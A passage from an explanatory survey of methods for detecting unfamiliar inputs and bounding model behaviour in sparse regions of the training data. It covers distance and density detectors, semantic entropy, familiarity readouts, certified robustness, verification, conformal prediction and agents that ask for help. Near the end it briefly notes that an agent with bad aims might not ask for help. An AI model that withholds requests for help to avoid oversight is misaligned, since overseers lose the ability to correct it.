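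The Mahalanobis distance can still miss holes in the training data. For the ring of labelled points with radius 1, each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so every training point scores about 1.41. The empty centre scores 0, which makes it look more familiar than any of the data. Detectors for classifiers usually compute a separate mean for each class and take the smallest distance, which helps detect inputs that fall between classes but not those in a hole inside a class.

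Distance-based detection also fails when a network gives different inputs nearly the same representation. Training doesn't require a classifier to preserve differences that don't affect its labels. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The same overlap would affect any other score computed from those representations.

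To measure how much information the representations had lost, the researchers trained a linear classifier on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with them, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on images of new classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet, when the representations came from a large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

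Many directions in a model's representations don't help distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the most useful ones raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

Developers can instead train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but this has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes. Another method trains the network to be uncertain on a large set of outliers. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most datasets but lowered accuracy by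 more than 10% on altered images of known classes, which the network should still have recognised.

### Estimated density

A density detector estimates p(x), which describes how common inputs like x are in the training data, and flags inputs with low values. Gu and Easwaran do this with a decision tree. They imagine artificial points spread evenly through the input space and build a tree that divides the space into boxes to separate these points from the training examples. Because the artificial points are evenly spread, the number in each box can be calculated from its volume without generating them. The system rejects inputs from boxes that contain too few training examples for their size. In their experiments, models generally made more errors in the boxes with lower scores. The edges of each box also show which kinds of examples to collect.

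Images have too many dimensions for density to be estimated by dividing the space into boxes and counting the training examples in each, so researchers have tried generative models that learn to estimate the density of whole images. Several studies found that these models can assign higher density to images from a different dataset than to images like those they were trained on.

One reason is that the densest point can be unlike any real example. Nearly all the points described earlier, with 100 coordinates drawn from a standard bell curve, lie about 10 units from the origin, yet the density at the origin is e⁵⁰ times as high as it is at that distance. Samples almost never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume.

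Even the exact density may not be the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar numbers is the same at −3 and 3, so both get the same score, although 3 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The AUROC of this detector is 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar curve far to the left assigns lower density to larger numbers, and its AUROC is 0.92, the highest possible. The best score is the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one, but the training data contain information only about the familiar density.

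The researchers found the same conflict in real representations. They fitted bell curves to ImageNet's classes, then made the fit progressively worse by replacing the measured spreads with equal ones, and detection improved at every step.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble of separately trained models can flag inputs on which its members disagree. The usual measure of disagreement starts from entropy, H, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes:

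H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement.

If two models each give A and B a probability of 50%, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each model's own prediction. The disagreement is the difference between these entropies, so here it is 0, and the input may be ambiguous. If one model is certain of A and the other is certain of B, the average prediction is the same, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. In this case, training has led the models to different rules.

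Disagreement among plausible classifiers tends to shrink as the training set grows, even for inputs the training data don't cover. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments with airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding familiar examples made detection worse because the classifiers became more alike. A shared inductive bias can also make models agree on an answer that the training data don't settle, as it can in ensembles of reward models.

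Training many models is expensive, so Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, estimate the disagreement from one. They look for directions in which the model's parameters can move without noticeably changing the training loss, then measure how much such moves would change the prediction:

E(x) = ‖Uᵀ g(x)‖,

where g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters, and the columns of U are the directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

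In the family f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), c is a flat direction because changing it does not affect the fit to the three examples at x = 0, 1 and 2. The score is the size of x(x − 1)(x − 2), the rate at which the prediction changes with c, so it directly measures how much the prediction at x can vary without affecting the fit. It is 0 at the three examples, 0.375 at x = 1.5 and 720 at x = 10.

On four datasets, the score's correlation with the spread of predictions among 20 trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. Its main limitation is that it considers only small changes to one model, so it can miss another rule whose parameters are very different. In another test, Madras and colleagues trained networks on data from a sine curve with a gap in the middle. The networks disagreed widely beyond the ends of the data but much less inside the gap, although the data didn't determine the answer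 there either.

### Differences in meaning between repeated answers

One model can also be compared with itself. The variance detector for diffusion models looks for instability while a single image forms, and a language model's operators can look for instability by asking the same question several times. Different wording alone doesn't matter, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore groups N sampled answers by meaning and computes

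SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Ten answers divided into groups of six, three and one give 0.90, and ten different answers give 2.30.

Semantic entropy is mainly used to detect hallucinations, which in language models are fluent but false or unsupported statements. It can't detect a false statement that the model makes every time. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often this happens. Among questions that led to hallucinations, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a benchmark of ambiguous questions to 99% on one about financial summaries. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy's AUROC on the paper's seven benchmarks was between 0.48 and 0.62.

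The probabilities of individual tokens can help detect hallucinations when all the answers agree. A score that combined the model's uncertainty about each token with the variation in its confidence between answers reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. However, when all the answers had the same meaning, 21% to 56% of hallucinations, depending on the benchmark, had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Measuring how similar the answers were, instead of sorting them into groups, raised the AUROC on the financial summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. Each benchmark had at most 200 questions, too few to rank the best methods reliably.

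Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table shows the AUROC of four of them on answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Average improbability of the answer's tokens | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
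| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

No type of detector was best for every task and model. The trained classifier also learned from labelled correct and incorrect answers in the same dataset, an advantage it would not have in a sparse region.

### Signals that a name is familiar

Before a language model begins to answer, its activations can show whether a name is familiar to the model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names in each category. He measured how concentrated the model's activity was in a few neurons for each prompt. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It separated famous names from obscure ones about equally well, so it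 was not merely detecting made-up words.

A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether its answer will be correct. Even the smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but a strict judge found its answers fully correct for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model's for 19. Semantic entropy, computed from five answers, was worse than activations at detecting invented names, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, but better at separating correct answers about famous athletes from wrong ones. The models almost never acted on the familiarity signal in their activations, declining to answer twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about athletes.

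A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested twelve models on 1,440 names, most of them real people and places ranked by how often readers viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages. Familiarity scores rose with popularity in models trained extensively on Polish text, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In two other model families, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, as one would expect if the scores reflect how well the pretraining data covered each name.

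The signal also appeared to influence behaviour in Gemma 4 12B, the only one of the twelve models that declined to answer on its own. Pushing activations along a familiarity direction could raise the refusal rate for famous names from 24% to 100%, or lower it for unknown names from 73% to 0%.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that such signals don't reveal errors about familiar subjects because internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject. An error based on a real association, such as giving the city where someone became famous as their birthplace, involves much the same recall as a correct answer. Errors with no such association are easier to detect.

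### Sparse autoencoders and the energy score

Names are only one kind of unfamiliar input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose a more general detector based on the sparse autoencoders that OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona" feature. The autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z and tries to reconstruct the activation from them:

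z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Its training loss is

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct ordinary activations with few features. It should need more features for an unfamiliar activation, reconstruct it poorly, or both.

To be sure which inputs were unfamiliar, the researchers trained a small language model from scratch on simple, typo-free stories. It read one character at a time, so typos couldn't change how a tokenizer divided the words. They then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard or changing capitalisation. The number of different active features rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth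 layer than with clean text.

The researchers call these extra features spurious concepts. "Spurious" may be too strong, since an autoencoder trained on typo-free text has no feature for typos and can only represent them with its other features.

They combine both signs of unfamiliarity in an energy score,

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its strength to the score, because log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. A feature active on half of them adds nothing, and a more common one lowers the score.

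The average score was 528 for clean stories, 569 when half the words had typos, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. The energy score was better than two standard detectors at separating clean stories from stories with typos:

| Detector | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Energy score | 0.82 | 0.999 |

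With 20% typos, the three scores were almost uncorrelated, so they measured different things. Energy scores from different layers identified nearly the same texts as unfamiliar. The separation was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, probably because its pretraining text already contained many typos.

Suresh and colleagues also measured how typos affect larger models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. When only 5% of the words in the questions had typos, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning suggested it had detected the typos. The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of typos.

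Part of the drop in accuracy may come from typos disrupting questions that the models had memorised. On a version of the test designed to exclude memorised questions, Llama's accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of the words. The researchers conclude that memorisation can't explain the whole effect, but it could explain why such a small change lowered accuracy so much on the original test.

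Developers can also use the energy score to choose training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on texts with typos, the tenth with the highest energy scores produced the same performance as the tenth with the lowest in two-thirds as many training steps. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts matched those for clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text, so much of the improvement was not specific to unfamiliar input.

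### When detection cannot be learned

No detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that this is impossible without restrictions on the data. If familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, the best boundary between them depends on the unfamiliar data, which the training examples contain no information about.

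*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data isn't enough to guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. Suppose the training data are 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Familiar data might fill the whole interval, or they might leave tiny gaps that contain all the unfamiliar data. If the gaps are narrower than the spacing between examples, the training data can't show which is true. More examples would rule out some gaps, but narrower ones would still be possible.

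Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from all the familiar data. The detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples are added. This is the distance rule for sparse regions with k = 1, so the theorem gives a condition under which that rule is reliable. If the familiar data also lie in a region of limited size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap and the density of either kind changes smoothly.

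These conditions may explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images tend to look very different from the familiar ones. However, a detector can only use this difference if it exists in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs differ, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks removed much of that difference from its representations.

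### Far from the data and undetermined by the data

An input can be far from the training data even when the data and a known rule together determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues built such a case with the function sin(x² + y²), which repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π. They took 1,200 training points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, then asked for values at distances between 2.2 and 4.

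At distance 3, for example, x² + y² is 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is the value of x² + y² at distance 1.65. That distance is inside the training range, so the two points must have the same answer. The same argument works for distances from about 2.70 to 3.33 and from 3.68 to 4, which included 56.3% of the queries.

A program that searched through formulas recovered the function from the training points and answered these queries correctly to about 16 decimal places. An ensemble of six neural networks had an error of 4.43, although the true values lie between −1 and 1, and the networks' disagreement with one another was only about a quarter of that error.

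Both distance and disagreement ranked the queries backwards. The answerable queries were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the rest. In a random pairing of an answerable query with one of the others, the answerable one is further from the data 69% of the time and produces more disagreement 67% of the time. A detector based on distance would therefore be most likely to decline queries that the repeating pattern already answered.

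Calling a query "answerable" here depends on accepting the rule that the function repeats. Other functions fit the 1,200 points equally well and never repeat. The remaining 43.7% of queries can't be answered from the repetition alone, but someone who trusts the full formula can answer them too. The experiment also favors the formula search, because the sine function was among its building blocks. When the researchers removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula without a warning. The poor fit to the training data would have revealed the problem here, but noise could make such a failure harder to notice.

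The opposite mismatch also occurs. The red square, for example, may be close to a red circle in the training data although its label is open. Most detectors measure something closer to distance from the data than to whether the data settle the answer:

| Detector | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Neither: how clearly one known class beats the others | An unfamiliar input with the features of a known class |
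| Distance | Distance from the data, in the chosen representation | A nearby input whose answer is open |
| Density | How common similar inputs are | A foreign input in a dense region |
| Ensemble disagreement | Undetermined answers, among the functions that training finds | An open answer on which every model has the same bias |
| Local ensemble | Undetermined answers, among small changes to one model | A different rule with very different parameters |
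| Semantic entropy | Neither: how much one model's answers vary in meaning | A false answer that the model repeats |
| Name familiarity | Pretraining coverage of a name | A false statement about someone famous |
| Energy score | How unusual an activation is for the autoencoder | An ordinary-looking input whose answer is open |

Most of the language-model tests above concern factual errors or unusual text, not a chatbot's conduct. All the language-model detectors in the table could score a request about well-known people in ordinary English as familiar, even if no fine-tuning example bears on how to respond. The request's distance from the prompts in the preference data would be more relevant, but neither that distance nor the detectors' scores can show whether anyone has decided what the chatbot should do.

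## Bounding behaviour in sparse regions

A detector can flag an unfamiliar input but does not limit what the model does with it. Several other methods do, some for inputs with no labelled example nearby. These methods all rest on assumptions, and most give their weakest limits far from the data.

### Limits on how fast an output can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

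|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Suppose a network has a Lipschitz constant of L = 2 and returns 0.9 for a known input. At a distance of 0.1 from that input, the output can differ by at most 0.2, so it lies between 0.7 and 1.1. At a distance of 3, it can lie anywhere from −5.1 to 6.9. If the output is a probability, the bound is useless at that distance, because a probability already lies between 0 and 1.

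The constant L limits how fast the network's output can change, but bounding its error also requires assuming that the true function changes slowly. If the true function has Lipschitz constant K and the network is exactly right at a labelled example, the error at distance d from that example is at most (L + K)d, because at worst the two functions change in opposite directions, each at its maximum rate. With L = K = 2, the error is at most 0.4 at a distance of 0.1. K is a property of the true function, so work on the network cannot establish it.

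For a classifier, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a radius within which the chosen class cannot change:

r = (s₁ − s₂) / (L√2),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores and L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change. The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, r is 0.99.

Finding a small L is the hard part. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but usually one that is much too large. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give 58, even if no input makes all ten stretch at once. Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, and train them to give the right class a large lead. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. The ordinary network's top class led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 erased the lead. The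 constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in a region. The simplest method pushes intervals through the layers. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x),

and inputs between 0 and 1. The first unit's output lies between 1 and 2, and the second's lies between 0 and 1. The difference must therefore lie between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is true but loose, since f(x) is exactly 1 for all these inputs. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x.

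The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods work well in practice but can make mistakes when they over-approximate severely. One remedy is to split the region. With two halves, the output interval for inputs between 0 and 0.5 shrinks to 0.5–1.5, and with ten pieces each interval shrinks to 0.9–1.1. Another remedy is to carry straight-line bounds through the layers instead of plain numbers. In this example, the two units' outputs are x + 1 and x, so their difference is exactly 1.

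The strongest verifiers combine the two, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). But when a verifier splits the inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Splitting on the hidden units avoids that problem, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

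When a network has few inputs, a proof can cover regions where nobody has collected data. One set of 12 problems in the competition came from control systems with two to six inputs. Tools had to determine whether a safety rule held for every state within fixed limits. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the rule in six cases and found a counterexample in the other six. Such a proof needs no labelled examples, but someone has to write the rule.

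Other experiments applied the idea to sentences, including questions about whether the user was talking to a robot. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings that kept its meaning, turned them all into vectors of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier then checked whether a small classifier gave every point in the box the same correct label. Of 1,080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 contained a point that the classifier got wrong. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, so a failure may be harmless. A pass doesn't guarantee the correct label for every rewording, because a new one can land outside the box.

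### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote. It adds random noise from a bell curve to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes under that noise, the result cannot change within a radius of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

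where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on A's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The method works with any classifier, including one whose inner workings are unknown, but it certifies the vote and not the original model. It also needs many runs, because one can only estimate p_A by sampling. If the classifier labels all of 100 noisy copies A, then p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 in the two-class case. If it labels all of 10,000 copies A, the radius is 1.60, roughly double for a hundred times as much computation.

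### The largest certified networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Lipschitz methods have gone further. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, one for a small radius and one for a larger one:

| Network | Parameters | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
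| VGG-16 | 138 million | Formal verification | The winning tool proved all 18 properties |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | Formal verification | The winning tool proved 123 of 200 properties |
| LipNeXt, small radius | 2 billion | Lipschitz bound | 57.0% correct, 41.2% correct and certified within 0.14 |
| LipNeXt, larger radius | 2 billion | Lipschitz bound | 41.0% correct, 22.4% correct and certified within 1 |

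These radii are small. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, a change of size 1 could alter every number by about two-thirds of the smallest brightness step, or move a single number from one extreme to the other. Neither change would alter what the photograph shows. The larger radius also reduced accuracy, and the second model classified 16 percentage points fewer images correctly.

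Language models are harder to certify. Standard attention multiplies one function of the input by another, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Text also needs its own measure of distance. One method they describe counts edits, and certifies how many a text can undergo without changing a classifier's answer. This gives a guarantee against typos, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

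Certifiers can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found exploitable flaws in a well-known Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but there were more adversarial examples within the stated radius than the certificates allowed. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large.

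In the competition, eight of thirteen tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, had no such errors. On some benchmarks, a false proof would have been very hard to detect. For example, one tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed most of the cases with known counterexamples.

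### Stable and wrong

All three methods certify that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently labels a teapot a dog, a certificate shows that it will also label slightly altered teapots dogs. Brau and colleagues make this point about their own definition and note that certifying correctness would require knowing the correct answer when the model runs.

Certified radii can even be larger in a sparse region than near the data. In the earlier example of a classifier whose two logits along one direction were 0.5t and 0.3t, the logits differ by 0.2t. If that difference never changes faster than 0.2 per unit of distance, the chosen class is stable within 0.2t/0.2 = t of the input. At t = 50, far from any training example, the certified radius is therefore fifty times what it is at t = 1.

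Researchers therefore count an image towards certified accuracy only if the model also classifies it correctly, which they can check on a test set because it has labels. For an unlabelled input far from the data, they have only the certificate and can't check whether the prediction is correct.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction does involve the truth. It returns a set or range of answers, and guarantees how often that range contains the correct one. For a model that predicts a number, it works as follows:

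1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute the size of the model's error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of failure. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return the range from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 90. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, and so inside the range. This holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets a wide range. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally probable.

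The guarantee is an average over inputs, so someone who checks only the overall rate would not notice if it failed in a sparse region. If 5% of inputs come from a region where the range never contains the right answer, the overall rate can still be 90%, as long as the range contains the right answer for 94.7% of the other inputs.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input with useful ranges unless it assumes more about the data. A tiny neighbourhood around an input x might contain only one in a million inputs. With 1,000 labelled examples, there is a 99.9% chance that none falls inside it. The examples would then look the same whether the correct answers there were ordinary or all a billion. A method that guarantees coverage at x in both cases has to include a billion in its range. The same argument works for every other number, so the range has to be unlimited.

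Developers can get coverage for groups they name in advance by calibrating separately on examples from each group. If a group has only eight examples, 90% coverage would require the ninth-smallest error in step 3, which doesn't exist, so the only safe range is again unlimited.

### What reweighting can repair

If a model's users differ from the people who supplied the calibration data, the examples are no longer exchangeable. Reweighting can correct for this when only the frequencies of inputs have changed. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration questions are in English and 20 are in Welsh, but users ask half their questions in each language. Each English example then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, each Welsh one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and q is calculated from the weighted errors. This weighting makes the estimate of q less precise. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 weighted examples are equivalent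 to about 64 unweighted ones.

This repair works only if the right answer to a given question has not changed and every kind of new input appears in the calibration data. If users start asking questions in Breton and no calibration example is in Breton, the method has no relevant examples to give more weight to. It can stay valid for those questions only by returning every possible answer. If it returns its usual ranges and 10% of questions are in Breton, the guarantee falls from 90% to 81%, because it covers only the other 90% of questions. Even where examples exist, the weights are estimates, and they are least reliable where examples are few.

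A search for high scores breaks the assumption in another way. The inputs it finds are not a random draw from the developers' calibration data, and it picks them partly because the model is wrong about them. The same limit applies when verification tools use conformal methods, as two tools in the competition did to handle networks too large for exact proofs. Their guarantees were only probabilistic, and a rule that holds for 99.9% of random inputs in a region can still fail at the one point an attacker looks for.

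### Asking for help

When no bound is tight enough to be useful, a system can act cautiously. A detector can trigger this caution, or a training loss can make declining the default. In some settings, the system can request instructions from a person.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. Its payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its overall success is the product of these chances. A 1% risk per round leaves a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds and a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. The agent can ask a mentor what to do a limited number of times. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

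Assuming more about the mentor avoids this problem. If the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, there is also an algorithm for the dangerous setting whose rate of asking the mentor and regret (how far it falls short of the mentor) both approach zero over time.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a later version that covers rewards in general, in worlds that the agent cannot reset. He shows why assumptions are needed with the example of two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. The agent cannot learn by trial and error because its first choice is permanent. Plaut therefore also assumes what he calls local generalisation, meaning that knowledge of the right action carries over to similar situations, but less reliably as they become less similar. The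 agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when the current situation is unlike any it has met before.

Under the theorem, the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew like the square root, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The agent therefore asks the mentor for help less often over time, but may never stop asking. In a world with many dimensions, the early period of frequent questions could also be very long, since almost everything is unfamiliar at first.

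Plaut's other conditions are that the agent can compute the similarity between situations perfectly, which he calls unrealistic, and that a mentor is available. The similarity condition is especially demanding for a language model, which has no single agreed measure of distance.

A second theorem doesn't require a mentor. In every situation the agent either acts on what it learned in training or abstains, which always earns 0. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what acting would have earned. The theorem assumes that acting is worthwhile in fully familiar situations and that the reward is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the distance between situations. If acting earns 1 in a familiar situation and the constant is 2, it must still earn something at any distance below 0.5. The agent explores outwards from familiar situations, stops acting where the results are bad,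 and always abstains beyond a certain distance. Its average shortfall from the best possible policy approaches zero if situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Abstaining must also be safe, which it may not be for a car in fast traffic.

### Caution in practice

The evidence from real systems is more modest. Plaut and his collaborators returned to the coin game, this time letting the agent hand control to a mentor that knew the goal. The two best methods were asking for help when the agent's highest action probability was low and asking at random on each step. Random asking worked because an agent that ignores the coin tends to wander for longer, so it is more likely to ask eventually. It would not have helped if the wrong goal had killed the agent. More sophisticated detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level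 whether to ask for help.

One experiment tested whether language models act more safely when they can quit a task. Twelve models carried out 144 tasks with simulated tools, and another language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Listing when they had to quit, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that simply urged the models to be safe, so the gain may not come from quitting itself.

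Plaut acknowledges that an agent with bad aims might not ask for help, and presents asking as a part of training rather than a way to catch a misaligned system. The idea is to make the agent uncertain about its own objective so that it has a reason to ask.

### Adding examples to the gap

The most direct way to fix a sparse region is to add labelled examples to it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests adding new kinds of decision. It also suggests varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the conversation or the setting, so that the model learns to ignore them.

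The post illustrates the difference between gaps with a program that recognises forks. If the program was trained on forks with three and five prongs, a four-pronged fork lies between its examples. A two-pronged fork lies beyond them in one respect, and a two-pronged wooden fork seen from below lies beyond them in several. Going from a chatbot to running the world would likewise take a model beyond its training examples in several respects. The post presents this as an argument, not a finding. According to the post, little research has directly tested how broader training affects alignment.

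Developers can produce such examples from written rules. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's published specification to make ten smaller ones of 8 to 13 rules each. One language model then tried to provoke another into breaking a rule. Whenever it succeeded, the researchers paired the bad answer with a compliant one, which the model being trained wrote when given the rules. The method looks for cases near the boundary of a rule, where ordinary data are probably sparse.

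Each specification yielded between 277 and 720 pairs. The table shows the average compliance score over the ten specifications, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A few hundred examples can evidently improve compliance with a particular set of rules. But the researchers measured each model against the specification it had trained on, so these scores are not evidence of good conduct in situations the rules don't mention.

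Evidence on that wider question is mixed. Training on chats about ethical dilemmas improved Claude's conduct in very different tests, but in OpenAI's experiment, training on documents about well-behaved AIs brought little benefit on realistic tasks. Training on one value can also change others, so a developer who fills one gap has to test again elsewhere. Training only the later layers can limit these side effects for some traits, but it would presumably also limit the spread of the behaviour the developer wants.

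### Why new gaps remain

Plaut argues that no training set can cover everything a widely used agent will meet, partly because the world keeps changing after training ends. Simple arithmetic supports his claim. If situations differ in just 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible combinations, and 720 examples can cover fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Counting combinations overstates the difficulty, because a model doesn't need an example of each one. In the coin game, for instance, changing 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent. Adding examples to fill a gap works well when they distinguish between two rules that had always given the same result, and the model then learns the rule its designers want. Rules that nobody has thought to distinguish remain a problem.

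Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and must now make it with a vase in the way. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the data would teach the robot how to treat vases, but not the next object that someone leaves on the worktop. The robot could instead ask what to do, which would work for any object if the robot notices it and someone is there to answer.
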